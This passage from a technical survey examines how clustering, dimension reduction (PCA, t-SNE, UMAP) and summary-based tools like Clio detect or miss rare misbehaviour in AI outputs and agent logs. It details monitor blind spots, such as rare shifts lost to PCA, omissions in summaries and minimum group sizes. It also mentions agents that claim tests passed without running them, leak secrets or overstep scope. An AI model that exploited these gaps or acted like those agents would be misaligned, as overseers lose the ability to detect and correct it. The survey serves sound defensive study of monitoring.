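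H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which rises as answers spread over more clusters. The two D terms measure how far answers are from their cluster centres. A larger β produces more clusters, and γ sets the balance between meaning and mechanism. The program starts with one cluster and splits it whenever the better fit outweighs the increase in H.

Cho and colleagues report that their method had a lower combined distance than k-means on either vector alone in 94% of settings. This is weak evidence because the combined distance is part of what their method minimises. In one typical setting, k-means on the mechanism vectors alone had a mechanism distance of 29.5, compared with 9.2 for the joint method. Part of that gap probably arises because k-means minimises squared distances from averages, while the score uses absolute distances from medians.

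A second test gives better evidence. It took a representative answer from each cluster, strengthened or weakened that answer's most influential features inside the model, and measured whether the model's preference for that cluster's answers changed accordingly. The rank correlation was 0.20 to 0.35 for the joint clusters and −0.13 to 0.05 for k-means on meaning alone. The joint clusters therefore reflect something about how the model produces its answers, although the relationship is modest.

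The groups may not match the behaviour a reviewer cares about. For a question about who sang a certain song, the three coarsest clusters differed in formatting and in whether the answer named a solo artist or described a band, but the artists named varied widely within each cluster. With five clusters, the band answers split into those that listed a group's members and those that described its genre. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Each feature is tied to a position in the prompt, so mechanism vectors can't be compared directly across prompts. This makes the method better suited to examining one suspicious prompt in depth than to searching a whole log.

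## Does reducing the dimension recover groups or invent them?

Reducing the dimension can recover groups when the coordinates it removes are mostly noise, but it can also make a weak or accidental grouping look strong. Analysts often cut embeddings from hundreds or thousands of coordinates to a few dozen or fewer before clustering, partly to save computation and partly in the hope of restoring the contrast between near and far points. The result depends on whether the method preserves distances, variance or neighbourhoods.

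### Random projection

Random projection replaces the original coordinates with a smaller number of random weighted sums of them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984, explains why this can work. In a standard version, for any n points and any ε between 0 and 1, some linear map into k dimensions multiplies every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that

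k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

With slightly more dimensions, a random map almost always works. The formula for k doesn't depend on the original number of coordinates. For a million texts and an error of 10%, k is about 11,800. That is far fewer than the millions of entries in a word-count vector, but more than the 3,072 numbers in a dense embedding, so the lemma doesn't justify shortening the embedding at all. In practice, dense embeddings can be shortened more than the lemma guarantees. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), a study of embedding compression, cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that deleting up to half of the coordinates at random does little harm to search and classification.

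When distances within and between groups are nearly equal, a method that preserves distances keeps them nearly equal, and its errors can hide the small difference. In the earlier example of two groups in 10,000 dimensions, squared distances averaged 20,000 within groups and 21,500 between them. Projecting the texts into 1,000 random dimensions keeps the ratio of those averages but increases the scatter, so the gap shrinks from 5.3 within-group standard deviations to 1.7. A text from the other group is then closer than a member of the text's own group about one time in ten, up from one in 55,000.

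### PCA and latent semantic analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most. It subtracts the average vector, finds the direction with the greatest variance, then finds the direction perpendicular to the first with the greatest remaining variance, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few dozen directions and discards the rest.

Reducing the dimension can restore contrast between distances. In the earlier example, 30 of 3,072 directions have variance 1 and the others have variance 0.1, so the standard deviation of the distances is only 1.6% of their mean. Using PCA to keep just the 30 major directions raises that ratio to 13%. The gain is useful only if the minor directions are noise. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) warns that keeping only a few components "risks removing meaningful variance".

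Latent semantic analysis applies nearly the same procedure to word counts or TF-IDF weights, usually without subtracting the average. It can connect texts that share no words. In a collection of four texts, "Deleted backups", "Erased backups", "Deleted" and "Erased", the last two have a cosine of 0. The strongest direction gives "deleted" and "erased" a weight of 0.5 each and "backups" a weight of 0.71. If the analyst keeps only that direction, "Deleted" and "Erased" are mapped to the same point, because both words occur with "backups".

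However, the same thing happens if we replace "erased" with "kept". Latent semantic analysis merges words that appear in similar contexts, and words for opposite actions on the same object often do. Real analyses retain a few hundred directions rather than one, but they preserve the difference between deleting and keeping a file only if it accounts for enough variance.

### A rare group that PCA discards

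Rare misbehaviour accounts for very little variance. Suppose ordinary outputs have variance 1 along some direction, and a share p of outputs is shifted by s standard deviations along it. The variance in that direction becomes

1 + p(1 − p)s²

| Share of outputs shifted | Size of shift | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 1.025 |
| 1% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4% | 5 | 1.96 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 1.90 |

In the first row, the shift raises the variance along its direction by only 2.5%. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it will discard this direction if enough others vary even slightly more.

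PCA would have trouble finding this direction even if all the others had a variance of exactly 1. With a million texts and 3,072 coordinates, chance alone makes the largest sample variance about (1 + √0.003072)², or 1.11, so a true variance of 1.025 does not stand out. A standard result in random matrix theory implies that PCA starts to detect the direction only when the collection exceeds about 3,072 / 0.025², or 4.9 million texts.

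The shifted outputs are easy to find for anyone who knows the direction of the shift, but knowing that amounts to knowing what misbehaviour to look for. In a million outputs, about 840 of the 1,000 shifted ones lie more than four standard deviations from the ordinary average along that direction, compared with about 30 of the ordinary ones.

Keeping all 3,072 coordinates doesn't solve the problem either. The shift adds 25 to a squared distance that averages 6,144 and has a standard deviation of 157, so almost all of a shifted output's nearest neighbours are ordinary outputs. Methods that start from neighbour lists therefore can't recover this group.

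### How t-SNE draws a map

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to preserve neighbourhoods rather than distances or variance. It usually produces a map with two dimensions:

1. For each text i, it gives every other text j a score of exp(−D² / 2σᵢ²), where D is the distance between them, and divides the scores by their total so that they add up to 1.
2. It chooses σᵢ separately for each text, so that each has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The analyst sets this number, called the perplexity.
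3. It averages the two scores for each pair, i's score for j and j's score for i.
4. It places the texts on a map and scores each pair there by 1 / (1 + squared map distance), again scaled to a fixed total.
5. It moves the points until the map scores match the original scores as closely as it can manage.

Step 2 hides differences in density. A tight clump of near-duplicates and a loose collection of related texts can take up similar areas on the map, because t-SNE adjusts σᵢ to the density around each text.

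Step 1 loses information about how far apart groups are. Suppose two texts in the same group are at distance 1 and two texts in different groups are at distance 3. If we add 1,000 to every squared distance, these distances become 31.64 and 31.76, a difference of 0.4%. This multiplies each score by the same factor, exp(−1,000 / 2σᵢ²), which cancels when t-SNE divides by the total, so the original and altered distances produce exactly the same maps.

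Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, turned this property into a theorem. Any t-SNE map, however cleanly it separates the groups, could also have come from data in which the groups are barely separated. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a text's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the nearest other group (b):

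silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

In the example above, the added constant reduces the silhouette from 0.67 to 0.004 without changing the map.

The same property can also help, because independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, which has little effect on t-SNE's map. Bergam and colleagues generated two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the maps looked much the same at every dimension, even though the distances became nearly equal. So t-SNE can recover groups that this concentration of distances makes hard to see. But the map doesn't show whether a gap between two groups reflects a large difference or a tiny one.

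Tiny differences can also be accidental. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, and so had essentially no groups, and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. By choosing the changes carefully, they could make t-SNE draw very different pictures. UMAP was also extremely unstable on these data. Ordinary noise isn't chosen to mislead, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

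### Outliers and hubs on the map

A t-SNE map can understate how isolated an output is. A text's scores add up to 1 even if every other text is very far away, so t-SNE has to place it near something. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large collection, the gap between a single outlier and everything else is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map. In their experiments, it was rarely more than 0.2 times that width.

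They also tested PCA and t-SNE on a sample of 5,050 real financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other points, while t-SNE mixed them in. This is consistent with the previous example. PCA works well when outliers are extreme enough to create variance of their own, and these data had only 30 coordinates. It fails when outliers are rare and only moderately unusual.

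Hubs, which are points that are the nearest neighbour of many others, cause the opposite problem by hiding real groups. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their average. It became the nearest neighbour of most points, and the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE map. On embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 such points halved the map's silhouette score for the true topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not lower the score, because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing groups.

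### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts with a list of each text's nearest neighbours, often 15. It gives each link a weight of

exp(−(distance − distance to the nearest neighbour) / σ)

and chooses σ separately for each text, so that the weights add up to a fixed total. If two texts give their shared link weights of a and b, the combined weight is a + b − ab. UMAP then arranges the texts in the new space by pulling linked texts together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. A setting called the minimum distance controls how tightly linked texts can pack.

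UMAP always gives an output's nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. It therefore ties an output that resembles nothing else in the log to some other output as strongly as it ties a near-duplicate to its copy. Adding the same amount to every distance leaves the weights unchanged, so UMAP can also make nearly equal distances look very different. A group of five can't fill a list of 15 neighbours, so at least ten places go to outputs from outside the group, which may pull the group into a larger one.

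UMAP's developers acknowledged some of these problems. *UMAP* (2018) warns that the new coordinates have no specific meaning, that the method favours local distances over long ones, and that noise in small samples can look like structure. It adds that detecting spurious results is a topic for further research. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), citing a 2019 work by Coenen and Pearce, also says UMAP is known to produce false structures and too many clusters when mishandled.

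### From embeddings to labelled groups

Many analyses combine UMAP with HDBSCAN in a sequence that Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, turned into a popular software package. BERTopic embeds each text, reduces the embeddings with UMAP, groups them with HDBSCAN and picks keywords for each group. It scores keywords with a version of TF-IDF that treats all the texts in a cluster as one long text:

weight of a word in a cluster = count in the cluster × ln(1 + A / count in all clusters)

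Here A is the average number of words per cluster, say 1,000. If "audit" occurs 40 times in one cluster and 50 times overall, its weight is 40 × ln 21, or 122. If "the" occurs 60 times in the cluster and 3,000 times overall, its weight is only 17.

Grootendorst reduces the dimension first because of distance concentration, citing Beyer and colleagues, but real text embeddings can keep considerable contrast, which weakens this reason. A more practical reason is that HDBSCAN needs some regions to be denser than others, and UMAP produces those differences. HDBSCAN is therefore measuring densities that UMAP has partly created. Grootendorst's own tests don't show whether the resulting groups are right, because they score how coherent and varied the keywords are, not whether the texts belong together.

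*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, uses the same sequence on messages from real and simulated users. It reduces 3,072 coordinates to 20 for HDBSCAN and to 2 for display. A language model then writes the labels from keywords and three central texts. A cluster must contain at least 1% of the messages in the main analysis and at least 0.5% in the finer one. Those limits suit an overview of topics, but behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of messages could not form its own cluster.

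### The Moltbook study

In February 2026, the AI security company 10a Labs applied this sequence to Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). It collected 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts. To focus on posts that had drawn attention, it kept only those with more than 50 comments and removed very short ones, which left 4,943 posts, about 2% of the collection.

UMAP reduced the embeddings to ten dimensions for clustering and, separately, to two for the published map. 10a Labs reports, without giving figures, that ten dimensions produced more accurate clusters than two. HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of 10, found 98 clusters. The largest, on agents' long-term memory, had 294 posts, and 13 clusters had only 10. The listed sizes add up to about 2,850 posts, so roughly 42% of the posts HDBSCAN processed belonged to no cluster.

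The 98 clusters give a plausible overview of popular topics, but it is less clear that they are 98 distinct topics. Two clusters are labeled "New Member Introductions" and "New Member Welcome Posts", and two others concern supply-chain security. Each pair could be two real topics or one topic that UMAP split. 10a Labs does not report repeating the analysis with another random seed or checking it against known labels.

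Clustering also played little part in finding the harmful posts. A language model classified all 228,684 posts using predefined categories of harm and marked 3,378 as malicious, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed those by hand. 10a Labs clustered the malicious posts only after this review, which produced 74 groups and left 22% of the posts ungrouped. In 67 of the 74 groups, the average post had fewer than 50 comments. The filter on comments had therefore probably removed most of the malicious posts before the first clustering.

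### Does UMAP improve agreement with known labels?

*German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark* (Wehrli, Arnrich and Irrgang, 2024) provides the clearest test on text. The researchers embedded German book descriptions, news articles and Reddit posts with 12 models, clustered the embeddings, and compared the clusters with known genres, news sections and forums. They scored the match with the V-measure, which is high when each cluster contains one category and each category stays in one cluster. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

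| Clustering method | Full embeddings | PCA, 2 dimensions | UMAP, 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 25.2 | 15.5 | 28.9 |
| Agglomerative (merges the closest groups) | 26.0 | 15.4 | 29.5 |
| HDBSCAN | not reported | 12.0 | 22.5 |

UMAP raised k-means scores by almost four points on average, although it slightly lowered the score on full book descriptions. PCA kept only two dimensions, which is a harsh test, so its low scores are weak evidence about how it would do with 50. UMAP with HDBSCAN scored lower than k-means on the full embeddings, but k-means had an advantage because Wehrli and colleagues gave it the correct number of categories.

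Other tests suggest a similar, moderate benefit. On the CIFAR-10 image collection, *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that clusters matched the labels for 81.8% of images after UMAP, 75.6% after PCA and 75.1% without reduction. When the labels recorded only which web dataset an image came from, accuracy was near chance in all three cases. UMAP did not create agreement with the labels where the embeddings had none, though a clustering method will still return groups in such a case. *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance* (2026) found no significant difference between PCA and no reduction on 20 real datasets. For text embeddings, *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that UMAP did well at extremely low dimensions, while PCA was no better for clustering than keeping the first coordinates.

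HDBSCAN's scores need particular care because it leaves some texts unassigned. *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) reports a purity of 0.67 for HDBSCAN after UMAP, compared with 0.35 for k-means, on 288 speeches. But HDBSCAN left 41.7% of the speeches unassigned, and the calculation counted each of these as a perfectly pure cluster of one. Purity is about 0.44 for the speeches that HDBSCAN did group, which removes most of its lead over k-means.

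All the text labels in these tests describe topics or sources. If honest and dishonest outputs differ less than outputs from different tasks do, a method that sharpens the strongest groups may do better on such benchmarks but worse at monitoring.

### Different seeds, different groups

UMAP uses a seed to start its layout and pick its random pairs, so runs with different seeds can group the same texts differently. *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026), a study of health misinformation on Twitter, ran the sequence ten times on one dataset, changing only UMAP's seed. The runs produced between 42 and 48 groups and left 37% to 40% of posts unassigned. Their average agreement was 0.71 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Because of this variation, the study did not report how many groups in that dataset contained posts likely to spread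 widely. *TriTopic* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 0.72 for standard topic-modelling software, although it presents a rival method, and finding instability in the standard software helps its case.

The choice of settings also affects how many sentences are grouped. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (Compton, 2025) analysed 1,140 BERTopic runs with varying settings. On the larger of two text collections, the number of sentences left without a group ranged from 41,846 to 62,180. About 20,000 sentences can therefore move in or out of the groups a reviewer sees because of choices unrelated to their content. Compton also concludes that forcing more sentences into groups mainly enlarges the biggest ones, but the evidence for that is shaky, since the relevant correlation was negative in one collection and positive in the other.

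### Can reading correct the map?

Defenders of these methods reply that a map is for exploration and that nobody should treat it as proof. They can point to theorems from 2018 and 2019, which Bergam and colleagues cite, showing that t-SNE preserves groups that are compact and well separated in the original data. An invented group does little harm if someone reads the outputs in it and finds that they have nothing in common. Hodoscope, the monitoring tool by Zhong and colleagues, uses t-SNE for exploration and leaves the judgement to a human reviewer.

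Reading posts from each group is a good way to check whether reducing the dimension invented it, and the work is manageable. Up to 20 posts from each of the 98 Moltbook groups is fewer than 2,000 in total. A reviewer who compares neighbouring groups may also find that two of them are really one.

Reading a sample of posts from each group helps much less with groups that the map no longer shows. A reviewer who reads 20 posts from a large, ordinary-looking group will probably miss the few unusual outputs that UMAP attached to it, and nothing on the map indicates that they are there. A team that clusters with UMAP should therefore still search for outliers in the original embeddings and read a sample of the outputs that HDBSCAN leaves ungrouped. On Moltbook, that sample would have come from about 2,100 posts.

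## Does clustering summaries written by a language model work better than clustering raw text?

Clustering summaries should group outputs by behaviour better than clustering raw text does, provided that the summaries describe behaviour. However, reviewers can no longer find anything the summaries leave out. PCA and UMAP work on embeddings in which topic, wording and behaviour are already mixed, whereas summarising happens before embedding. A language model writes a sentence or two about each text, and the program then embeds and clusters those sentences.

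### How Clio works

Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, is the best-documented system of this kind. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. A program can compute some facets directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku) reads the conversation and answers a question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" It answers in English, in at most two sentences, and leaves out names.
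2. **Embed the answers.** An embedding model turns each answer into 768 numbers.
3. **Group them with k-means.** The number of groups depends on the number of conversations and can reach many thousands.
4. **Name the groups.** A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reads 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words that sets the group apart.
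5. **Build a hierarchy.** Clio embeds the names and descriptions and uses k-means to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40 groups. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every group to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. The process repeats until the top level is short enough to browse.

The number of categories shrinks by a constant factor from each level to the one above. With three levels, 1,000 groups at the bottom and ten categories at the top, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has 100 categories.

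Unlike BERTopic, Clio clusters all 768 numbers in each embedding and uses UMAP only to draw a map for analysts. Anthropic tried other clustering methods and found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though conversation types form a continuum. Many borders between groups therefore depend on where k-means happened to put its centres.

Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. The instructions for writing the summaries and the group descriptions both forbid identifying details. Clio also drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated grader found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

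### The question decides which differences survive

Take the four outputs from the office assistant again. A summariser could describe them in answer to either of two questions.

| Output | What did the user ask for? | How did the assistant respond? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delete the audit log | It did what the user asked |
| B | Delete the audit log | It refused |
| C | Email the price list | It did what the user asked |
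| D | Email the price list | It refused |

With the first question, A and B have the same summary, so their embeddings are identical and no clustering method can separate them. With the second, A has the same summary as C, and B has the same summary as D. Word counts kept both differences, but the summaries keep only one, which the analyst selects by choosing the question.

Clio is usually set to summarize the user's request, so conversations can get the same summary whether the model complied or refused. That suits a study of how people use a chatbot. A team looking for misconduct by the model needs summaries of the model's actions, preferably written under an instruction to leave out the subject of the task.

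Clustering can group outputs by behaviour even if the summaries keep some information about the topic. In the earlier example of two tasks and two behaviours, k-means with two groups separated the tasks. If summaries cut the task's share of each vector's squared length from 0.60 to 0.10 and raised the behaviour's share from 0.10 to 0.30, k-means would separate honest from dishonest outputs instead.

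Summaries also even out length, format and language. Long test results no longer outweigh a short action, because a two-sentence summary can give the action half the space. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a privacy-focused system from Google modelled on Clio, summarises conversations before embedding them to bring those with the same content but a different structure closer together. This is a reason for the design, not a measured effect.

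### What a summary leaves out

Clustering can't recover information that the summaries leave out. Suppose a log contains 79 bad steps, as in the case Zhong and colleagues examined, and the summariser mentions the telltale command for only one in five of them. About 16 of the bad steps could then form a group. The other 63 would have ordinary summaries and be scattered among ordinary groups, so even a reviewer who read every summary would miss them.

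The loss is likely to be larger for long agent sessions. *TraceDance* reports an average of 52 tool calls per session for agents running in Claude Code, a coding tool. A two-sentence summary can't mention them all, so the summariser has to leave some out. It may omit an important action that looks routine to a model, just as the judge in the coding benchmark passed an agent that had looked up the official fix.

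One reply to this objection is that a summariser only has to mention an action, while a judge has to recognise that it is wrong. "The agent read the project's change history and then wrote the fix" is a neutral description, but hundreds of such summaries in one group could catch a reviewer's attention. This works only if the summaries are specific enough to include the action. Anthropic encourages this by telling the model to assume neither good nor bad faith and to be specific about potentially harmful conversations.

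Summaries can also contain errors. Anthropic lists invented details, misread slang and missed sarcasm among the risks. A reviewer who opens the original conversation will notice an invented detail, but has no reason to open a conversation whose summary omits the important part.

### How well Clio did in tests

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known subjects. Researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude divided these into narrower subjects, wrote requests in 15 languages with varied lengths and tones, and continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20.

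It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English. Instructing the model to write every summary in English probably helps, since it removes the language difference before the embedding step.

Clio's accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical subjects. Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlapping categories such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Clio also performed worse when it had to generate the top categories itself. It put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

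The test was easier than real monitoring. Each conversation was written to fit one category, so a short summary could capture what mattered. The categories were also subjects rather than behaviours of the assistant. The 94% is a score for the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the summaries contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to cluster the same outputs with and without summaries and compare both results with known behaviours. Zhong and colleagues did run Hodoscope without its summaries in their work on rare misbehaviour.

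People also checked samples of Clio's work on real conversations:

| What they checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of random conversations | 100 | 93% accurate |
| Summaries of conversations flagged as potentially harmful | 100 | 98% accurate |
| Group membership | 5,904 assignments in 183 groups | on average, 3% of a group's members did not clearly belong |

With a sample of only 100, the true accuracy for random conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics omitted some of the requests. The model usually kept the more harmful ones, which is better for safety work than losing them. But this offers little protection against a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet, because the model can only favour requests it identifies as harmful.

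### What the summaries cost

Anthropic estimates that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 in model fees. Summarising accounts for $45.00 of that, because it is the only step where a model reads every conversation. The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per conversation, a 300-token prompt and a 100-token summary.

Agent sessions are much longer. By the end of an average Claude Code session in *TraceDance*, the model's input had grown to about 62,000 tokens. At the same prices, summarising 100,000 sessions of that length would cost about $1,580. That is still much less than paying people to read them, but each new question requires another pass over the full texts.

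### Coordinated abuse and classifier errors

Clio's clearest successes came when many conversations resembled one another. Besides the spam accounts mentioned earlier, Anthropic found a large group of conversations from many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play, as well as accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Investigators examined the accounts themselves before removing them. In several of these schemes, the format varied enough to evade simple text matching, but the summaries still fell into the same groups.

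Anthropic also ran Clio when new kinds of misuse seemed likely. It did so in October 2024 after launching a model that could operate a computer's desktop. Before the US elections that year, a model selected conversations related to politics or voting, Clio grouped them, and staff reviewed the groups. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the usage policy already banned. The review helped enforce the policy, but it is not evidence that Clio reveals unforeseen harms.

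Another use was to find mistakes in existing safety classifiers. For 500,000 conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed pointed to specific errors:

- The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons.
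- They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes.

A group of similar disagreements suggests a fault that engineers can fix, while a single disagreement might be noise. This comparison treats the model's ratings as correct. The ratings agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84), but if the rating model and the classifiers miss the same kind of problem, both will give those conversations low scores and the group won't stand out.

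Nearly all of these findings are about what users did. Anthropic also states that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

### What followed Clio

Clio is still in use. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, reports that Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and in August 2026 presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers use it to study Claude usage.

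Other developers have adopted the method. *TraceDance*, published in September 2026, applied it to 10,000 coding sessions and 10,000 sessions of general tool use. A model wrote one short phrase for each session's domain and another for its type of task. K-means sorted each set of phrases into 20 groups, and a stronger model named the groups and checked whether they were coherent.

That analysis mapped what the agents were working on, and the developers used a different procedure to find out how they misbehaved. A model read the sessions and extracted potentially undesirable behaviours with supporting evidence, and a stronger model grouped equivalent findings. The developers then kept only recurring types that a program could locate in the logs, which left 28 families, such as leaking secrets or claiming that tests had passed without running them. Because only the extracted behaviours are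 grouped, each summary can describe the problem instead of the task, but the collection omits any behaviour that the first model does not flag.

Dar describes several commercial and open-source tools for debugging agents in similar terms. These tools use language models to look for problems in the logs, and use clustering only to organise the results.

### Clustering every step without summaries

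Taxi instead embeds the raw text of every agent step and clusters the steps with k-means. A language model names each group from a small sample, so it doesn't have to read every step. Users can also search the full text with database queries and pattern matching.

Dar gives two reasons. First, he considers having a language model read every run prohibitive in production because of cost, delays and providers' request limits. Second, agents' text is very regular. Tool names, error messages and command formats recur word for word, so an exact search can often find a behaviour that an embedding only approximates.

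Cost is a weaker objection to summarising than it seems. At the prices in Clio's estimate, summarising a million steps of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $450. A company that logs a million steps a day would therefore pay about $164,000 a year for a single question. That may be too much for a debugging tool, but not for monitoring a model that could cause serious harm. Delays and request limits may be bigger obstacles than cost.

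Dar acknowledges that long texts are hard to cluster, because a step may contain long blocks of code unrelated to the differences a user cares about. In a demonstration from the same report, four agents each checked 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws, producing 87,140 steps. Matching patterns written for the agents' typical phrases grouped the steps by behaviour, such as tracing where data came from or recovering from an error, while clustering embeddings separately for each tool grouped them by subject, such as database queries or web forms.

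Clustering by subject can still show where agents fail, even when it doesn't show what they did wrong. All four agents judged warnings about network security correctly only about a quarter of the time, but were almost always right about code they identified as third-party or not in production use.

To group the agents' mistakes, Dar used a decision model, which picks from a fixed set of answers and gives a probability instead of writing text. The model scored 11,760 sampled steps individually for signs of a mistake, with file names, paths and programming languages masked. Another procedure, which was instructed to ignore the type of vulnerability, the project and the language, sorted the 594 highest-scoring steps into 28 categories. One category contained agents that treated a failed search as confirmation of their conclusion. Hiding the topic and having a model judge each step let Taxi group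 mistakes by behaviour, much as summaries about behaviour would. Dar calls this part of the system experimental and has not yet tested it end to end.

Dar also describes five cases from real use, most of which came from plain k-means on raw steps:

- A search tool silently reported "no matches" for valid search patterns.
- Agents investigated material outside the scope that the user had set.
- Agents looked up the same unchanging fact in thousands of separate runs.
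- Agents repeatedly tried to use a tool that nobody had installed.
- An expired credential caused failures in many unrelated runs.

These cases show that clustering raw steps can reveal problems that don't make a task fail. But Dar calls them anecdotal and works for the company that built Taxi. The report doesn't include how many groups users opened without finding anything, or which problems they missed. Four of the five cases are technical faults or waste, which are easy to cluster because they produce nearly identical text each time. Only the scope violation resembles the misconduct that safety monitoring is meant to catch.

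A team that clusters summaries can also keep the original texts searchable. When a reviewer finds a telltale command, they can then search for that exact command to find every other step that contains it, including steps whose summaries omit it.

### Minimum group sizes and rare events

A minimum group size protects users' privacy, because a description of three people's conversations might identify one of them. But with a minimum of 25 conversations, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations can't form a visible group until the collection reaches about 2.5 million, and then only if every instance falls into the same group. Requiring a minimum number of accounts can also hide frequent misbehaviour if it all comes from one customer's account.

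*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this trade-off on 3,000 synthetic conversations, many of which contained planted strings such as invented email addresses. When the group descriptions quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Setting a minimum group size of 25 and automatically removing strings that looked like personal details reduced this to zero, but also reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

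The 32 remaining groups contained 93% of the planted strings. Since the strings were spread at random, the minimum group size probably hid about 40% of the groups but only about 7% of the conversations. That would matter little in a study of common uses, but someone searching for unusual behaviour would miss much of it. The removal step included patterns for the planted strings themselves, which makes the result of zero leaks less impressive. The leak rate without protection doesn't apply to Clio, because Clio's descriptions don't quote users.

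Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical conversations mixed into real ones. They found that an outsider who adds conversations to the collection can sometimes learn private facts about another user from the published descriptions. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, they recovered the user's medical history in up to 65% of cases and were almost never wrong when they claimed to have done so. The attack worked on fewer conversations when the collection was larger, and the automated privacy check missed major leaks. An outside audit during the pilot programme had found no way to identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not adequately consider this kind of attack. They conclude that only formal guarantees are enough to protect privacy. One of them also helped develop Urania, which offers such a guarantee.

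Urania uses differential privacy. Let x and x′ be two collections that differ by one conversation. For every possible set E of published results, the system must satisfy

P(result in E, given x) ≤ e^ε × P(result in E, given x′) + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one conversation hardly changes what the system publishes, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. To achieve this, Liu and colleagues add random noise to the clustering, the group sizes and the keyword counts. A language model then writes each description from a few keywords, without access to the conversations. The protection applies to single conversations, so it is weaker for someone who has had many.

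The next table gives the total ε for four settings. Each total includes an ε of 1 for building the list of keywords. The last column gives the share of topics that Urania preserved compared with a simplified version of Clio without formal privacy.

| Setting | Total ε | e^ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
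| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 150 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the first and last settings. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this loss to their clustering method, so a better one might preserve more topics. With the current method, the settings that keep most topics provide only a very weak guarantee, since a factor of 24 million is almost no limit.

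The definition also limits detection. Suppose a reviewer reads only the published descriptions and raises a false alarm for one harmless collection in 1,000. If δ is negligible, the chance of noticing a single added bad conversation is at most e^ε × 0.001, which is 0.3% for ε = 1 and 15% for ε = 5. Better clustering cannot raise this limit, because the system hides every individual conversation, including the one a reviewer wants to find. The limit rises quickly when many conversations show the same behaviour, which is why formally private reports can still describe common uses.

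Anthropic deals with the conflict by running Clio differently for safety investigations. It turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, lets investigators trace results to accounts, and restricts access to a few authorised staff. Even then, k-means tends to absorb very small groups into larger ones. Anthropic keeps the numbers of groups it uses secret because they would reveal how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own group. Outside researchers and auditors who receive only the filtered descriptions can study common behaviour but can't check whether the developer missed something rare. The conflict is milder for logs from a developer's own test runs, which contain little or no user data and need fewer privacy filters.

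## Do concept features from sparse autoencoders give usable groups?

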